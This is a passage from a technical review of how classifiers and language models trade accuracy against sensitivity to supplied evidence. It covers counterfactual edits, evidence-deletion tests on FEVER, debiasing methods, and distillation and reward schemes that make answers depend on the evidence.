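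Three small models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 mini and Qwen-Plus) each gave the correct label for 52 of 87 pairs. They were all correct on the same 42, which divide as follows:

| Evidence in the conversation | Jointly correct answers |
|---|---|
| Sufficient, and supports the answer | 8 |
| Partial or absent | 28 |
| Sufficient, but supports the opposite answer | 6 |

With ordinary prompts, 48–49% of all answers requested from each model were correct but unsupported. Requiring a decisive quotation from the participant, along with a check of its subject, period and scope, left that share at 47–54%. Requiring a quotation can't supply evidence that the conversation lacks, and a model that doesn't decline to answer can still quote a remark that is merely on the topic.

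Telling the models to decline when the conversation was insufficient worked better, reducing correct but unsupported answers to 21–40% of the total. However, the models now answered only 34.5–67.8% of the questions, and at least 69% of their correct answers still lacked sufficient support.

The models probably did better than the figure of 8 out of 42 implies. A conversation establishes that a symptom is absent only if it rules out every part of the symptom, and no pair in the reference labels meets this standard. Every correct answer of "no symptom" therefore counts as unsupported, even if the person denied having the symptom. The reference labels also came from a panel of language models. When Xu, Zhu and colleagues altered the evidence in known ways, individual models on the panel recognised the intended change in only 4–28% of cases, compared with 80–92% for people. Still, when human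 annotators relabelled a sample, the average share of correct answers without sufficient support fell only from 81.8% to 79.1%.

These results also do not show that the models ignored the conversations. About 83% of all pairs in the benchmark lack sufficient evidence, so roughly that share of correct answers would be unsupported even if correctness were unrelated to support. A model may have made a reasonable guess from partial evidence. The results do show that label accuracy gives credit for such guesses, and even for answers that contradict the text, but gives none to a model that declines to answer.

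#### Citations added after the answer

A quotation can fully support an answer that came from prior knowledge, just as the cited sentences in FEVER can. A model may answer "30 days" because that is the usual notice period, and only then look for a clause to cite.

*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied texts, likewise separates whether the texts support a reasoning step from whether the step reflects how the model reached its answer. Checking citations measures only support, so it can catch an invented clause but not a real one that the model found after reaching its answer.

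Requiring the quotation before the answer helps somewhat. Language models generate text in order, so a quotation can influence the answer only if it comes first. But the model may have settled on "30 days" from the start and selected a quotation to match, as the selector in the film example picked "disappointed" after settling on "negative".

### Adding a counterfactual test

Suppose clause 12 of a contract sets the notice period at 30 days, and a model told to answer only from the evidence answers "30 days" and quotes the clause. A reader can confirm that the clause exists and supports the answer. If a selector had passed only clause 12 to a separate predictor, the reader would also know that the predictor saw no other part of the contract. The reader still wouldn't know in either case whether the answer would have been "60 days" if the clause had said so.

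A counterfactual edit to the clause can show whether a model answers from the evidence alone. If the model still answers "30 days" after the edit, it has broken the constraint, however good its first citation was. For a system with a selector, the tester should also edit words outside the selection that ought not to affect the answer, because editing only the selected words could miss the system's reliance on other words. If the label changes when "Iran" becomes "Hawaii", the selected word was not the real basis of the decision.

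To test whether a model follows a rule to decline when the evidence is insufficient, evaluators need matched documents with and without the key information, as in the road-scene test. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) defines faithfulness by how a model responds to such pairs. A correct answer when the key information is missing suggests that the model used prior knowledge.

Such pairs still leave out the case where the document contradicts what the model learned in training. *Thomson* (2026), which describes models intended partly for legal work, uses FaithEval's unanswerable and inconsistent questions but not its counterfactual ones. A model could do well on both kinds by declining to answer when a contract lacks the information and pointing out when two clauses conflict, but still give the usual notice period when a contract clearly states an unusual one.

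The constraint makes the counterfactual test easier to interpret. If a passage states that wood is magnetic and the prompt is only "Why do branches float?", a model that answers "wood is buoyant" may have read the passage and sensibly rejected it. If the prompt also tells the model to use only the passage, that answer breaks the instruction, even if a user would sometimes prefer it.

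## Accuracy and evidence sensitivity in classifiers

Developers can train a classifier to depend on its evidence instead of only instructing it to. This training may lower its accuracy on ordinary test data, where prior knowledge and shortcuts can also produce correct answers. Fact-checking classifiers are convenient for measuring both effects because they have a label for missing evidence, "not enough information".

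### Deleting the sentences a model cites

Deng and colleagues built a test called Fact-Ablated Evaluation, which deletes whatever evidence the model itself cites:

1. The model receives a claim and a set of sentences. It labels the claim and cites the sentences that justify the label.
2. The tester deletes the cited sentences and asks about the same claim again.
3. The tester deletes any sentences the model cites this time, and continues for four rounds of deletion.

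The correct label is "supported" or "refuted" for every claim in the test. As in the Queen example, a model that depends on its evidence would switch to "not enough information" once the decisive sentence is removed.

Let a₀ be the share of claims that the model labels correctly with all the sentences, and a₁ to a₄ the shares for which it gives that same correct label after each round of deletion. The test has three measures:

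Immediate Sensitivity (IS) = 1 − a₁ / a₀

End-State Retention (ER) = 1 − a₄ / a₀

Ideal Offset (IO) = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4

Higher is better for all three. A high End-State Retention value means the model has kept few of its original labels, despite the metric's name. IO does not divide by a₀, so a model can improve it just by being wrong more often from the start.

These are the results on FEVER, in percent. The last two rows are versions of Llama-3.1-8B that Deng and colleagues trained for the task.

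| Model | Accuracy | IS | ER | IO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24 | 54.91 | 78.21 | 71.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.19 | 66.95 | 95.45 | 84.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.08 | 43.79 | 67.85 | 62.83 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.78 | 75.15 | 98.33 | 90.72 |
| Llama, standard fine-tuning | 96.18 | 10.75 | 11.02 | 14.36 |
| Llama, trained with deletions (REAL) | 95.66 | 99.06 | 99.99 | 99.69 |

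GPT-4o-mini still labelled 39% of all claims correctly after the sentences it had cited were removed, and 19% after four rounds of removal. Keeping a label is not always a fault, because the remaining text may still settle the claim. The model may have cited the wrong sentence, or a second sentence may be enough to reach the same label. If the model cites nothing, no evidence is removed. A switch from "supported" to "refuted" is a mistake that raises IS, but such switches were rare, at most 2.98% for any model and dataset.

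Among the untrained models, GPT-4o-mini is more accurate than Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and less sensitive. Deng and colleagues describe this as a clear trade-off, but four models are too few to establish one, and Llama is about as accurate as Qwen though much less sensitive. The pattern could also come from how readily each model answers "not enough information". That label is never correct in this test before the deletion, so a model that favours it loses accuracy at first and gains sensitivity afterwards. This is probably why Gemini labelled only 48.62% of the climate claims in Climate-FEVER correctly. These models are also older and smaller than the leading ones, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

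### Training with the evidence deleted

Standard fine-tuning made Llama much more accurate and much less sensitive. The fine-tuned model still gave the correct label for 86% of all claims without the sentences it had cited. Its training data contained only claims with sufficient evidence, so it had no examples of the "not enough information" label and may largely have stopped using it. This explains part of its low IS. But guessing between the other two labels would be correct far less than 86% of the time, so the model must also have drawn on prior knowledge, the wording of the claims or sentences it had not cited.

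Deng and colleagues' alternative, REAL, shows the model each training claim twice. With all the sentences, the target is the correct label and its evidence. With the decisive sentences deleted, the target is "not enough information" and no citation. Training minimises the sum

−log P(correct label and evidence | claim, all sentences) − log P("not enough information", no evidence | claim, remaining sentences).

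This works only if the deletion removes every sentence that settles the claim. FEVER's annotators missed some, as the 34 extra sentences about Akshay Kumar showed. Deng and colleagues therefore asked three language models to find further evidence and kept the sentences that at least two of the models chose.

On FEVER, REAL raised IS from 10.75 to 99.06 and lowered accuracy by only half a point compared with standard fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues then tested the same trained models on three other datasets. The table includes a version trained with the additional evidence labels but no deletions. This is the fairest comparison for REAL because it isolates the effect of the deletions.

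| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, added evidence labels | Accuracy, REAL | IS, standard | IS, REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.18 | 96.06 | 95.66 | 10.75 | 99.06 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 90.04 | 91.07 | 89.39 | 9.77 | 92.19 |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.45 | 84.79 | 74.86 | 3.92 | 95.58 |
| Check-COVID | 87.91 | 91.08 | 88.90 | 9.24 | 92.64 |

REAL is more accurate than the original Llama on all four datasets, so Deng and colleagues are right, in that comparison, that its sensitivity does not reduce accuracy. But when the evidence labels are the same, the deletions lower accuracy on every dataset, by 0.4 points on FEVER, about two on SciFact and Check-COVID, and ten on Climate-FEVER.

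Unlike the other datasets, Climate-FEVER uses isolated sentences from several sources as evidence instead of one coherent document. A model that has learned to decline when something is missing will probably decline more often on such fragments. The standard model hardly needed the sentences it cited, since it still labelled 81% of the claims correctly after the first deletion. However, it had cited only about a third of the annotated evidence, so much of the rest was still available.

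REAL's near-perfect sensitivity scores call for some caution because its training and the test both delete evidence and treat "not enough information" as the right response. The test includes no edits that reverse a decisive sentence, so it doesn't show whether REAL would change "supported" to "refuted" when it should. It also lacks a control that deletes an irrelevant sentence, which would detect a model that answers "not enough information" whenever anything is missing.

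Deng and colleagues also compared the models' internal states as evidence was deleted with their states when given only the claim. On three of the datasets, the original Llama's state became more similar to its claim-only state as evidence was removed, while the REAL version's similarity changed less. The shift was small on SciFact, where average similarity rose from 0.427 to 0.456, and on Climate-FEVER the two models' uncertainty ranges overlapped. These results are consistent with REAL reducing reliance on prior knowledge, but they are much weaker evidence than the change in the model's answers.

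### What a shortcut is worth

A shortcut can raise a model's score on an ordinary test by supplying correct answers where the model misreads the evidence. Suppose a fact-checking model reads the evidence correctly for 800 of 1,000 claims, and the wording of the claim points to the right label for 140 of the other 200. The model scores 94% if it falls back on the wording for those 200 claims and 80% if it declines to answer them, although it reads the evidence equally well in both cases. The gain shrinks as the model reads more accurately. A model that reads 950 claims correctly would gain only 3.5 points from a fallback with the same success rate, and one that reads every claim correctly would gain nothing.

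Researchers measured this drawback in earlier language models when they tried to train shortcuts away, which is called *debiasing*. One common method, product of experts, adds a second model that receives only the claim. During training, the developer multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and scores the result against the correct label. If a false claim contains "did not" and the claim-only model gives "false" a high probability, the combined answer is nearly right whatever the main model predicts, so the main model learns little from that example. It learns mostly from claims whose wording is unhelpful or misleading. After training, the developer discards the claim-only model.

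In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) compared this with other methods by training BERT on FEVER and testing it on two versions of Schuster and colleagues' Symmetric set, which pairs each claim with evidence for and against it.

| Training method | FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8% | 57.9% | 64.4% |
| Product of experts | 83.3% | 61.7% | 65.5% |
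| Less weight on claims with telltale phrases | 85.5% | 61.7% | 66.5% |
| Confidence regularization | 86.4% | 60.5% | 66.2% |

Product of experts raised accuracy by 3.8 points on the first Symmetric set and lowered it by 2.5 on FEVER. Giving less weight to claims with telltale phrases produced the same gain but lowered FEVER accuracy by only 0.3 points, so most of the 2.5-point loss came from the product-of-experts method rather than from giving up the shortcut.

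Utama and colleagues attribute the loss in accuracy to wasted training data. Product of experts largely ignores examples that a shortcut can solve, even though they may still teach the model something about reading. In a model trained this way to avoid the word-overlap shortcut that HANS exposes, the lost accuracy came largely from such examples. When the researchers added the shortcut model back, ordinary accuracy recovered, but performance on HANS became as poor as before.

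Their own method, confidence regularization, keeps these examples and lowers the confidence that the model should have in them. An ordinary "teacher" model first assigns each label *j* a probability p_j. Let β be the probability that the shortcut model gives to the correct label. The new training target for label *j* is

p_j^(1 − β) / Σ_k p_k^(1 − β).

If the teacher gives the three labels 90%, 5% and 5%, and β is 0.8, the targets become about 47%, 26% and 26%. The model still learns which label is correct, but relying on a cue that makes it very confident reduces its training loss by less. When β is close to zero, the teacher's probabilities hardly change.

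This method avoided the loss on FEVER but not on Quora Question Pairs, where a classifier judges whether two questions mean the same. A classifier could solve almost 80% of the training examples from word overlap alone, so few were left to teach it anything else. Utama and colleagues tested the classifiers on PAWS, whose question pairs share most of their words but usually differ in meaning. Ordinary BERT recognised only 9.8% of the differing pairs. Confidence regularization raised this to 19.8%, and product of experts to 49.9%. On the ordinary Quora test, however, accuracy on pairs with the same meaning fell from 88.4% to 85.0% with confidence regularization and to 80.8% with product of experts. Adding 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data helped, and confidence regularization then reached an overall accuracy of 77.05% on the remaining PAWS pairs, compared with 71.63% for ordinary training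 on the same data.

Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, built a shortcut model from the main model's early layers and trained both at the same time. They too report better results on tests without the shortcuts while keeping high accuracy on ordinary ones.

#### Shortcuts that nobody has identified

These methods mostly require the developer to know the shortcut in advance. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, proposed a way around this for images. They reasoned that if a very simple network can solve an example of a hard problem, it has probably used a shortcut. They therefore trained a simple network first, and then weighted each example in a larger network's training by

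w = 1 − (probability that the simple network gives to the correct label).

One experiment added a small coloured line to 30% of the training images, red for one category and blue for the other. After ordinary training, the larger network did very well on images with their own category's line but badly on images with the other category's line. With the weights, its accuracy was similarly high on both and on images without a line, though slightly lower than after ordinary training where the line was helpful.

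The network that sets the weights must be too simple to learn the genuine features of the images. When Dagaev and colleagues used a second large network instead, it learned those features too, and the weighting suppressed useful examples. The large network's weights identified altered images with 70.0% accuracy, no better than calling every image unaltered, compared with 91.5% for the simple network's weights.

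A capable network can rely on a shortcut more heavily than a simple one. Dagaev and colleagues trained both on handwritten digits whose colours revealed the answer. The larger network scored 99.9% on coloured test digits and 38.4% on ordinary ones, while the simple network scored 97.0% and 61.7%. The two networks were only about three points apart on the coloured digits. Dagaev and colleagues suggest treating such a small gap as a warning that a shortcut may be present, since a very simple network should not come so close to a capable one on a hard task.

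#### Subtracting the shortcut afterwards

A developer can also correct a model's answers after training instead of changing how it is trained. *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents CLEVER, a method that trains one model on claims with evidence and another on claims alone, then subtracts the second model's output from the first's. In one example, the claim and the evidence list the same states for an optional method of execution, except that one has Idaho where the other has Virginia. The model trained with evidence gave "supported" 89%, but the claim-only model gave it 98%. After subtraction and rescaling, the correct label, "refuted", led by 54% to 46%.

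CLEVER raised BERT's accuracy from 72.1% to 84.7% on the Symmetric set and from 78.1% to 90.2% on a "Hard" set of claims that cannot be labelled correctly from their wording alone. The Hard result overstates the method's benefit because, with only two labels, a claim-only model that is wrong on every item always scores the wrong label higher, so subtracting its output, as CLEVER does, always helps. On ordinary data the claim-only model is often right, and subtraction then lowers the correct label's score relative to the other. Xu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that subtraction can remove useful information from a claim, but their comparison of methods leaves out the ordinary test set, where this loss would appear.

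### Testing the object and the shortcut separately

Artificial images let researchers control exactly how reliably a shortcut predicts the correct label. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained networks to name the garment. They added one of three shortcuts to the training images: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background paired with each garment, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the images.

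They then tested each network on two kinds of cut-down image, one with only the garment on a plain background and one with only the shortcut. The difference between its accuracies,

Φ = accuracy on the garment alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone,

is positive if the network does better with the garment. With the coloured square, the ResNet18 network did better with the shortcut at all three strengths. With backgrounds and tints, it usually did better with the garment when the shortcut was weak, and increasingly with the shortcut as it became more reliable.

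Neither accuracy alone shows which cue the network follows when it has both, so Dembinsky and colleagues also ran two tests with complete images. One test kept the training data's link between shortcut and garment, and the other assigned shortcuts at random. As the link grew stronger, accuracy rose on the first test and fell on the second. If a square indicates the correct garment 95% of the time, a network that follows only the square scores 95% on the first test. A network that ignores the square and recognises 85% of garments scores ten points lower, even though it is better at the actual task.

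The most effective remedy was to also train the network on the garment-only images. This raised accuracy on the test with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 points on average for the shortcuts that masking could remove, and often lowered accuracy on the test that kept the link. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the garment and so survives the masking. The reported gains may be slightly too high, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each remedy by its accuracy on that same test with random shortcuts.

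Other remedies trained the network so that maps of its most influential pixels would highlight the garment. The average share of map weight that fell on the garment rose by up to 14 points, but accuracy with random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points. Removing the shortcut from the training images therefore changed what the network used much more than improving the maps did.

### When stability becomes a fault

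Training can also make a classifier so stable that it ignores its evidence. Much early work on image classifiers tried to stop tiny, meaningless changes to an image from altering the label. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that the same networks could also be too insensitive. The researchers could change the content that defined the category in almost any image without changing the network's internal activations. They blamed this partly on cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct label. Once a network uses one feature that predicts the label well, using another does little to reduce this loss.

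Training a classifier to ignore meaningless changes can make it more likely to miss meaningful ones. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist all sufficiently small changes were more likely than undefended ones to miss a change that altered the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) found that even models with mathematically guaranteed stability missed such changes.

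If a developer defines "small" badly, a classifier cannot both ignore small edits and respond to every edit that changes the correct answer. Suppose a classifier is guaranteed to give the same answer to any two inputs that differ by less than some amount, and an edit below that amount changes the correct answer. The classifier must then be wrong on at least one of the two inputs. In text, changing a notice period from 30 to 60 days alters one number, while a harmless paraphrase may alter every word. Training a model to ignore edits that alter few words could therefore teach it to miss some that change the correct answer.

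The conflict is between stability and sensitivity, so it doesn't imply that a sensitive classifier must be less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues also trace the excessive stability to standard datasets, which contain features that predict the label but hardly respond to small changes in the input. A classifier can score well on these datasets by relying on such features alone.

### Whether the trade-off is forced

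If the evidence determines the answer to every question, a model that interprets it perfectly is both fully accurate and fully sensitive to the evidence. Accuracy and sensitivity can conflict only when the model interprets the evidence imperfectly or when the evidence doesn't determine the answer. Even then, how much they conflict depends on what the model learns from its training data and which answers the test counts as correct.

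*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen et al., 2022) suggests that accurate classifiers may not detect when evidence is missing. The researchers deleted phrases or whole sentences from the evidence in three fact-checking datasets and asked people whether the rest was still sufficient. Their test set, SufficientFacts, contains only cases that three classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) had labelled correctly before the deletion. In 1,000 of these cases, all three still classified the evidence as sufficient, but people judged it insufficient in 430.

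The classifiers detected some missing details more often than others. If the claim is that a film came out on 1 October 2001 and the evidence gives 1 October 2011, deleting the year from the evidence leaves the claim unsettled. The classifiers detected 63% of cases with a missing date but only 21% of cases with a missing adverb, such as "heavily" in a sentence about who revised a screenplay.

There was a trade-off between the classifiers as Atanasova and colleagues first trained them. ALBERT was the best at recognising insufficient evidence and the worst at recognising sufficient evidence, while BERT was the reverse. They then added three kinds of example to the training data:

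- evidence with a phrase or sentence deleted, labelled as insufficient if two other classifiers agreed that it was
- the full evidence plus an irrelevant sentence that shared words with the claim, with the original label
- the irrelevant sentence alone, labelled as insufficient

All three classifiers improved on both SufficientFacts and the ordinary test for all three datasets. On HoVer, whose claims require evidence from several articles, BERT's macro F1 rose from 58.2 to 75.0 on SufficientFacts and from 80.8 to 81.9 on the ordinary test. Unlike the test used by Deng and colleagues, these ordinary tests include claims with insufficient evidence, so a model can gain accuracy by learning to recognise them. The examples with an irrelevant sentence also teach the model not to decline just because the evidence has changed.

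Sensitivity had a measurable downside in a study of pain detection, but the task did not make it inevitable. In *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate facial muscle movements from an image and then detect pain from those estimates. A standard formula defines the pain label using six of the movements. During training, they set one estimate at a time to zero and required the pain prediction to change if that movement was one of the six and to stay the same otherwise.

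This raised the overlap between the movements the network relied on and the six that define the pain label from 0.08 to 0.57. The network's ability to rank images with pain above those without it fell from 0.83 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the six movements define the label, a network that measured them perfectly could detect pain perfectly. The drop therefore reflects errors in measuring the movements, which other facial cues had presumably helped offset.

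Huynh and colleagues intervened on the network's internal estimates, not on the images, so they did not directly test evidence sensitivity. But their work shows that such training depends on knowing which evidence is relevant. In a related experiment on emotions, they scrambled the list of movements that mattered for each emotion, and the network learned to rely on the wrong ones, yet its accuracy was no lower than with the original list.

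These results suggest that the trade-off mostly comes from the data and the training method. Classifiers lose accuracy when their training data has too few examples that a shortcut cannot solve, when debiasing discards useful examples, or when the test gives credit for lucky guesses but never for justified refusals. Better examples can prevent much of this loss, although the Quora results show that developers may need to collect them specially.

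The ten points that REAL lost on Climate-FEVER could reflect excessive caution or better judgement. Human annotators could settle this by reading the claims that only the standard model labelled correctly, together with the sentences it received. If they can label the claims from those sentences, REAL has become too cautious and needs more training on fragmentary evidence. If they also answer "not enough information", the standard model was labelling those claims correctly without sufficient evidence.

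## Accuracy and evidence sensitivity in generators

Generators can also become more accurate while becoming less sensitive to their evidence. Xu and colleagues measured this in *on-policy distillation*, which trains a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student writes its own answers to the training questions, and at each word, training moves the student's next-word probabilities towards the teacher's.

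### Distillation on scientific papers

The student was a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter version. The main tests used QASPER, a set of 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing. Xu and colleagues compared distillation with two simpler methods. One trained the student on correct answers alone, and the other trained it on the teacher's written reasoning that had led to a correct answer.

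| Training | Accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Answer retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Correct answers | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| Teacher's written reasoning | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |

The more a method raised accuracy, the more it lowered counterfactual accuracy. On about 10% of all questions before distillation and 19% afterwards, the student answered correctly, then kept that answer after an edit had made it wrong, despite being prompted to use only the supplied document. On PeerQA, a smaller set of questions taken from peer reviews, distillation raised accuracy by 2.1 points and lowered counterfactual accuracy by 2.6.

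Distillation raised the student's accuracy on paraphrased documents from 48.7% to 51.9%, almost the same gain as on the originals, and most of the gain remained when the researchers inserted irrelevant paragraphs. These results suggest that distillation had not simply made the student worse at handling edited text. The student did get worse at noticing missing evidence. When the researchers deleted the decisive passages, it correctly declined to answer 22.0% of the time before distillation and 14.4% afterwards. Experts checked individual statements in the answers without knowing which training method had produced them, and found that the share lacking support in the source rose from 28.5% to 38.3%.

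The effect was largest where the student already favoured the original answer. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the untrained student favoured each answer without the document, and divided the questions into four groups by that preference. Distillation raised retention from 12% to 17% in the group with the weakest preferences and from 29% to 49% in the group with the strongest. This is consistent with training having strengthened answers from prior knowledge, but doesn't prove it, because questions with well-known answers may differ from the others in other ways.

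### Losing sensitivity partway through training

A second experiment found a similar pattern in puzzles that leave little room for prior knowledge. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) used ProsQA, in which each puzzle describes a network of connections in words and asks which of two candidates can be reached from a starting point. They trained models with COCONUT, a method that gradually replaces written reasoning steps with internal states that a person cannot read. For 405 of 500 test puzzles, they found a small change to the connections that made the other candidate correct, and confirmed each change with a search program.

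The researchers tested GPT-2 repeatedly during training. For ten passes through the training data, two and then three internal states stood in for written steps. Over those passes, the model's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but the share of its correct answers that it changed correctly after an edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Late in training, it was right on 96.8% of puzzles after edits that preserved the answer, but on only 20.9% of the same puzzles after edits that changed it. It had probably learned to rely on some cue other than the path through the network.

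The timing suggests that the training schedule caused the loss of sensitivity. When Jin and colleagues delayed the switch to internal states, sensitivity also fell later. When they trained the internal states to represent the written steps those states had replaced, sensitivity improved in the later stages. These models are tiny by current standards, but a model with a billion parameters showed the same decline.

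### Showing the teacher the decisive passage

Distillation can also raise accuracy and sensitivity together. In one variant, Xu and colleagues gave the teacher the exact passage that settled each question and the student only the ordinary document. The student's accuracy rose to 60.6% and its counterfactual accuracy to 52.6%, while retention fell to 14.8%. All three figures are better than before any training. Telling the teacher only which paragraphs held the evidence gave 57.3% accuracy, 47.8% counterfactual accuracy and 22.8% retention.

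This is likely because a teacher searching a long paper sometimes misses the decisive sentence and relies on prior knowledge instead, which the student learns to imitate. When the teacher is given the passage, its corrections depend more on the evidence. Someone must mark the decisive passage for every training question, so Xu and colleagues treat the method as a test of what limits distillation rather than a practical training method.

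Other changes to the training had mixed effects on the two scores. One variant used a different formula for the mismatch between student and teacher. Compared with standard distillation, it raised counterfactual accuracy by 6.5 points to 45.7% but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points to 48.9%. Another variant used the teacher's corrections only at the quarter of positions where the student was least certain, and accuracy fell to 43.8% and counterfactual accuracy to 36.9%. Across all nine versions of distillation, the published scores for accuracy and counterfactual accuracy have a correlation of about +0.78, or about +0.33 without the two versions in which the teacher received help finding the evidence. Both correlations are positive, so they give no evidence that a more accurate student must be less sensitive.

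### Training on pairs of documents

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues train the student on two versions of each document that support different answers to the same question. The student answers from each version, and the teacher corrects both answers as before. An additional loss term trains the student to prefer the right answer for each version.

Let D₀ and D₁ be the two documents and a₀ and a₁ the answers they support. Let s(a | D) be the average log-probability per token that the student gives to answer *a* after reading document D. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The additional loss is

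L = max(0, m − [s(a₀ | D₀) − s(a₁ | D₀)]) + max(0, m − [s(a₁ | D₁) − s(a₀ | D₁)]),

where *m* is a required margin, set to 0.2. The loss is zero only if the student prefers a₀ by at least the margin when it reads D₀, and a₁ by at least the margin when it reads D₁.

Suppose one version of a contract gives a notice period of 30 days and the other gives 60. A student that ignores the contract might give "30 days" a score of −0.5 and "60 days" a score of −1.5 in both cases. The first term is then zero, because the right answer scores one point higher than the wrong one. The second term is 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2, because the wrong answer now scores one point higher. A student that ignores the contract cannot reduce the loss below 2*m*, or 0.4, whatever scores it gives.

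On QASPER, this training gave 51.9% accuracy, 42.7% counterfactual accuracy and 25.9% retention. It kept 85% of the accuracy gained through standard distillation and recovered 66% of the counterfactual accuracy lost through it. Across both datasets and two student sizes, it kept 80–85% of the gain and recovered 54–66% of the loss. The margin was necessary, because adding the edited documents without it had not raised counterfactual accuracy.

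The remedy is only partial, since counterfactual accuracy and retention were still worse than before training. The student trained on correct answers alone did slightly better on both measures (43.8% and 23.7%) and was only 1.7 points less accurate. Differences this small may be due to chance, but they make it hard to call paired distillation the better choice for a developer who cares mainly about sensitivity.

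### Rewarding answers that depend on the evidence

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to be sensitive to evidence. The model writes several answers to the same question, each answer gets a score, called a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Since a reward for correctness alone can't distinguish an answer based on the evidence from a correct guess, two recent methods add a reward that depends on the evidence.

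#### Blanking out part of an image

*Evidence-RL* (2026) applies this idea to questions about images. For each answer that the model gives, the researchers remove the information in one region of the image and measure how much less probable the answer becomes:

s(region) = log P(answer | full image) − log P(answer | image without the region).

They calculate this drop for a region that contains an object relevant to the question, and for three other regions of the same size. The difference between them, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, gives a margin *m*. The reward is approximately

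correctness × ½(1 + tanh(m / 0.2)) + 0.1*m*.

A correct answer that depends equally on all the regions receives about half credit. In one example, the model twice answered that a car had four wheels. The answer based on the usual two pairs of wheels received a reward of 0.11, while the one based on counting the car's unusual arrangement of wheels received 0.78.

This training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model's average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 61.2% to 67.1%. One of the largest gains, from 12.2% to 26.4%, was on FREAK, whose images contradict common expectations, such as glasses with only one arm. This gain suggests that the model relied more on the image. But FREAK does not pair each image with an ordinary version, so it is a less direct test than a counterfactual edit.

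To isolate the effect of the evidence reward, the researchers trained a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the same data with and without it. Average accuracy was 62.5% before training, 61.2% after training with the correctness reward alone and 73.8% with the evidence reward. The gap between the two trained models probably overstates the value of the evidence reward, because training with the correctness reward alone seems to have damaged the model more generally. It lowered accuracy on MMMU, a university-level exam benchmark, from 66.2% to 36.0%. On FREAK, the correctness reward alone raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.7% and the evidence reward brought it to 23.1%, so about two thirds of the improvement came without any reward for using the evidence.

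A model trained in this way can also lose marks for declining to guess. Some ScienceQA benchmark questions come with a blank image. One asks whether a cement truck has a mass of 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The untrained model chose 20 tons and was marked correct, while the trained model replied that it could not determine the answer from the image and was marked wrong. On eight benchmarks without images, average accuracy fell by only 0.27 points, so the training did not suppress prior knowledge in general.

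#### Rewarding useful searches

Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-3D*, trained models to answer questions about three-dimensional scans of rooms. The model first asks a tool for evidence, such as the position of an object or a picture of it, and then answers. For each request, the researchers calculate an evidence gain:

log P(correct answer | returned evidence) − log P(correct answer | placeholder),

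averaged over the tokens of the answer. Requests with a larger gain than the model's other requests for the same question earn a higher reward. This mainly teaches the model to ask for useful evidence, since the reward does not directly test whether the final answer would change with it.

Hu and colleagues then edited the evidence the tool returned. They compared the fully trained model with its starting point, a model trained on worked examples.

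| Model | Original evidence | Edits that change the answer | Edits that preserve the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 49.7% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| CARE-3D | 56.8% | 55.9% | 56.8% |

Accuracy rose by 7.1 points and counterfactual accuracy by 12.5. CARE-3D corrected 47 of the 103 wrong answers that the first model had also given without the evidence.

These comparisons lack a model trained for correctness alone, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the evidence reward. In a separate comparison on MSQA, a benchmark of questions about such rooms, the starting model scored 58.1. Rewards for correct answers and proper formatting raised the score to 62.6, and adding the evidence reward raised it only to 63.2. The complete method, which also makes the model try tools it seldom uses, reached 65.7. The evidence reward helped more on a stricter test that requires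 correct answers to every question about an object, raising the score from 22.9 to 25.4.

The choice of comparison also matters for such a reward. When Hu and colleagues measured the gain against a different tool's output instead of a placeholder, the complete method's MSQA score fell to 21.2. The other tool's output may have contained useful evidence, in which case a good request would have earned little credit.

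### Learning to search during pretraining

Both of these methods adjust a model that already has its prior knowledge. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) instead changed *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They inserted search queries and retrieved passages into the training documents, just before facts that a search could supply. The model learned to predict the documents and the queries but not the retrieved passages, so it could use them without having to memorise them.

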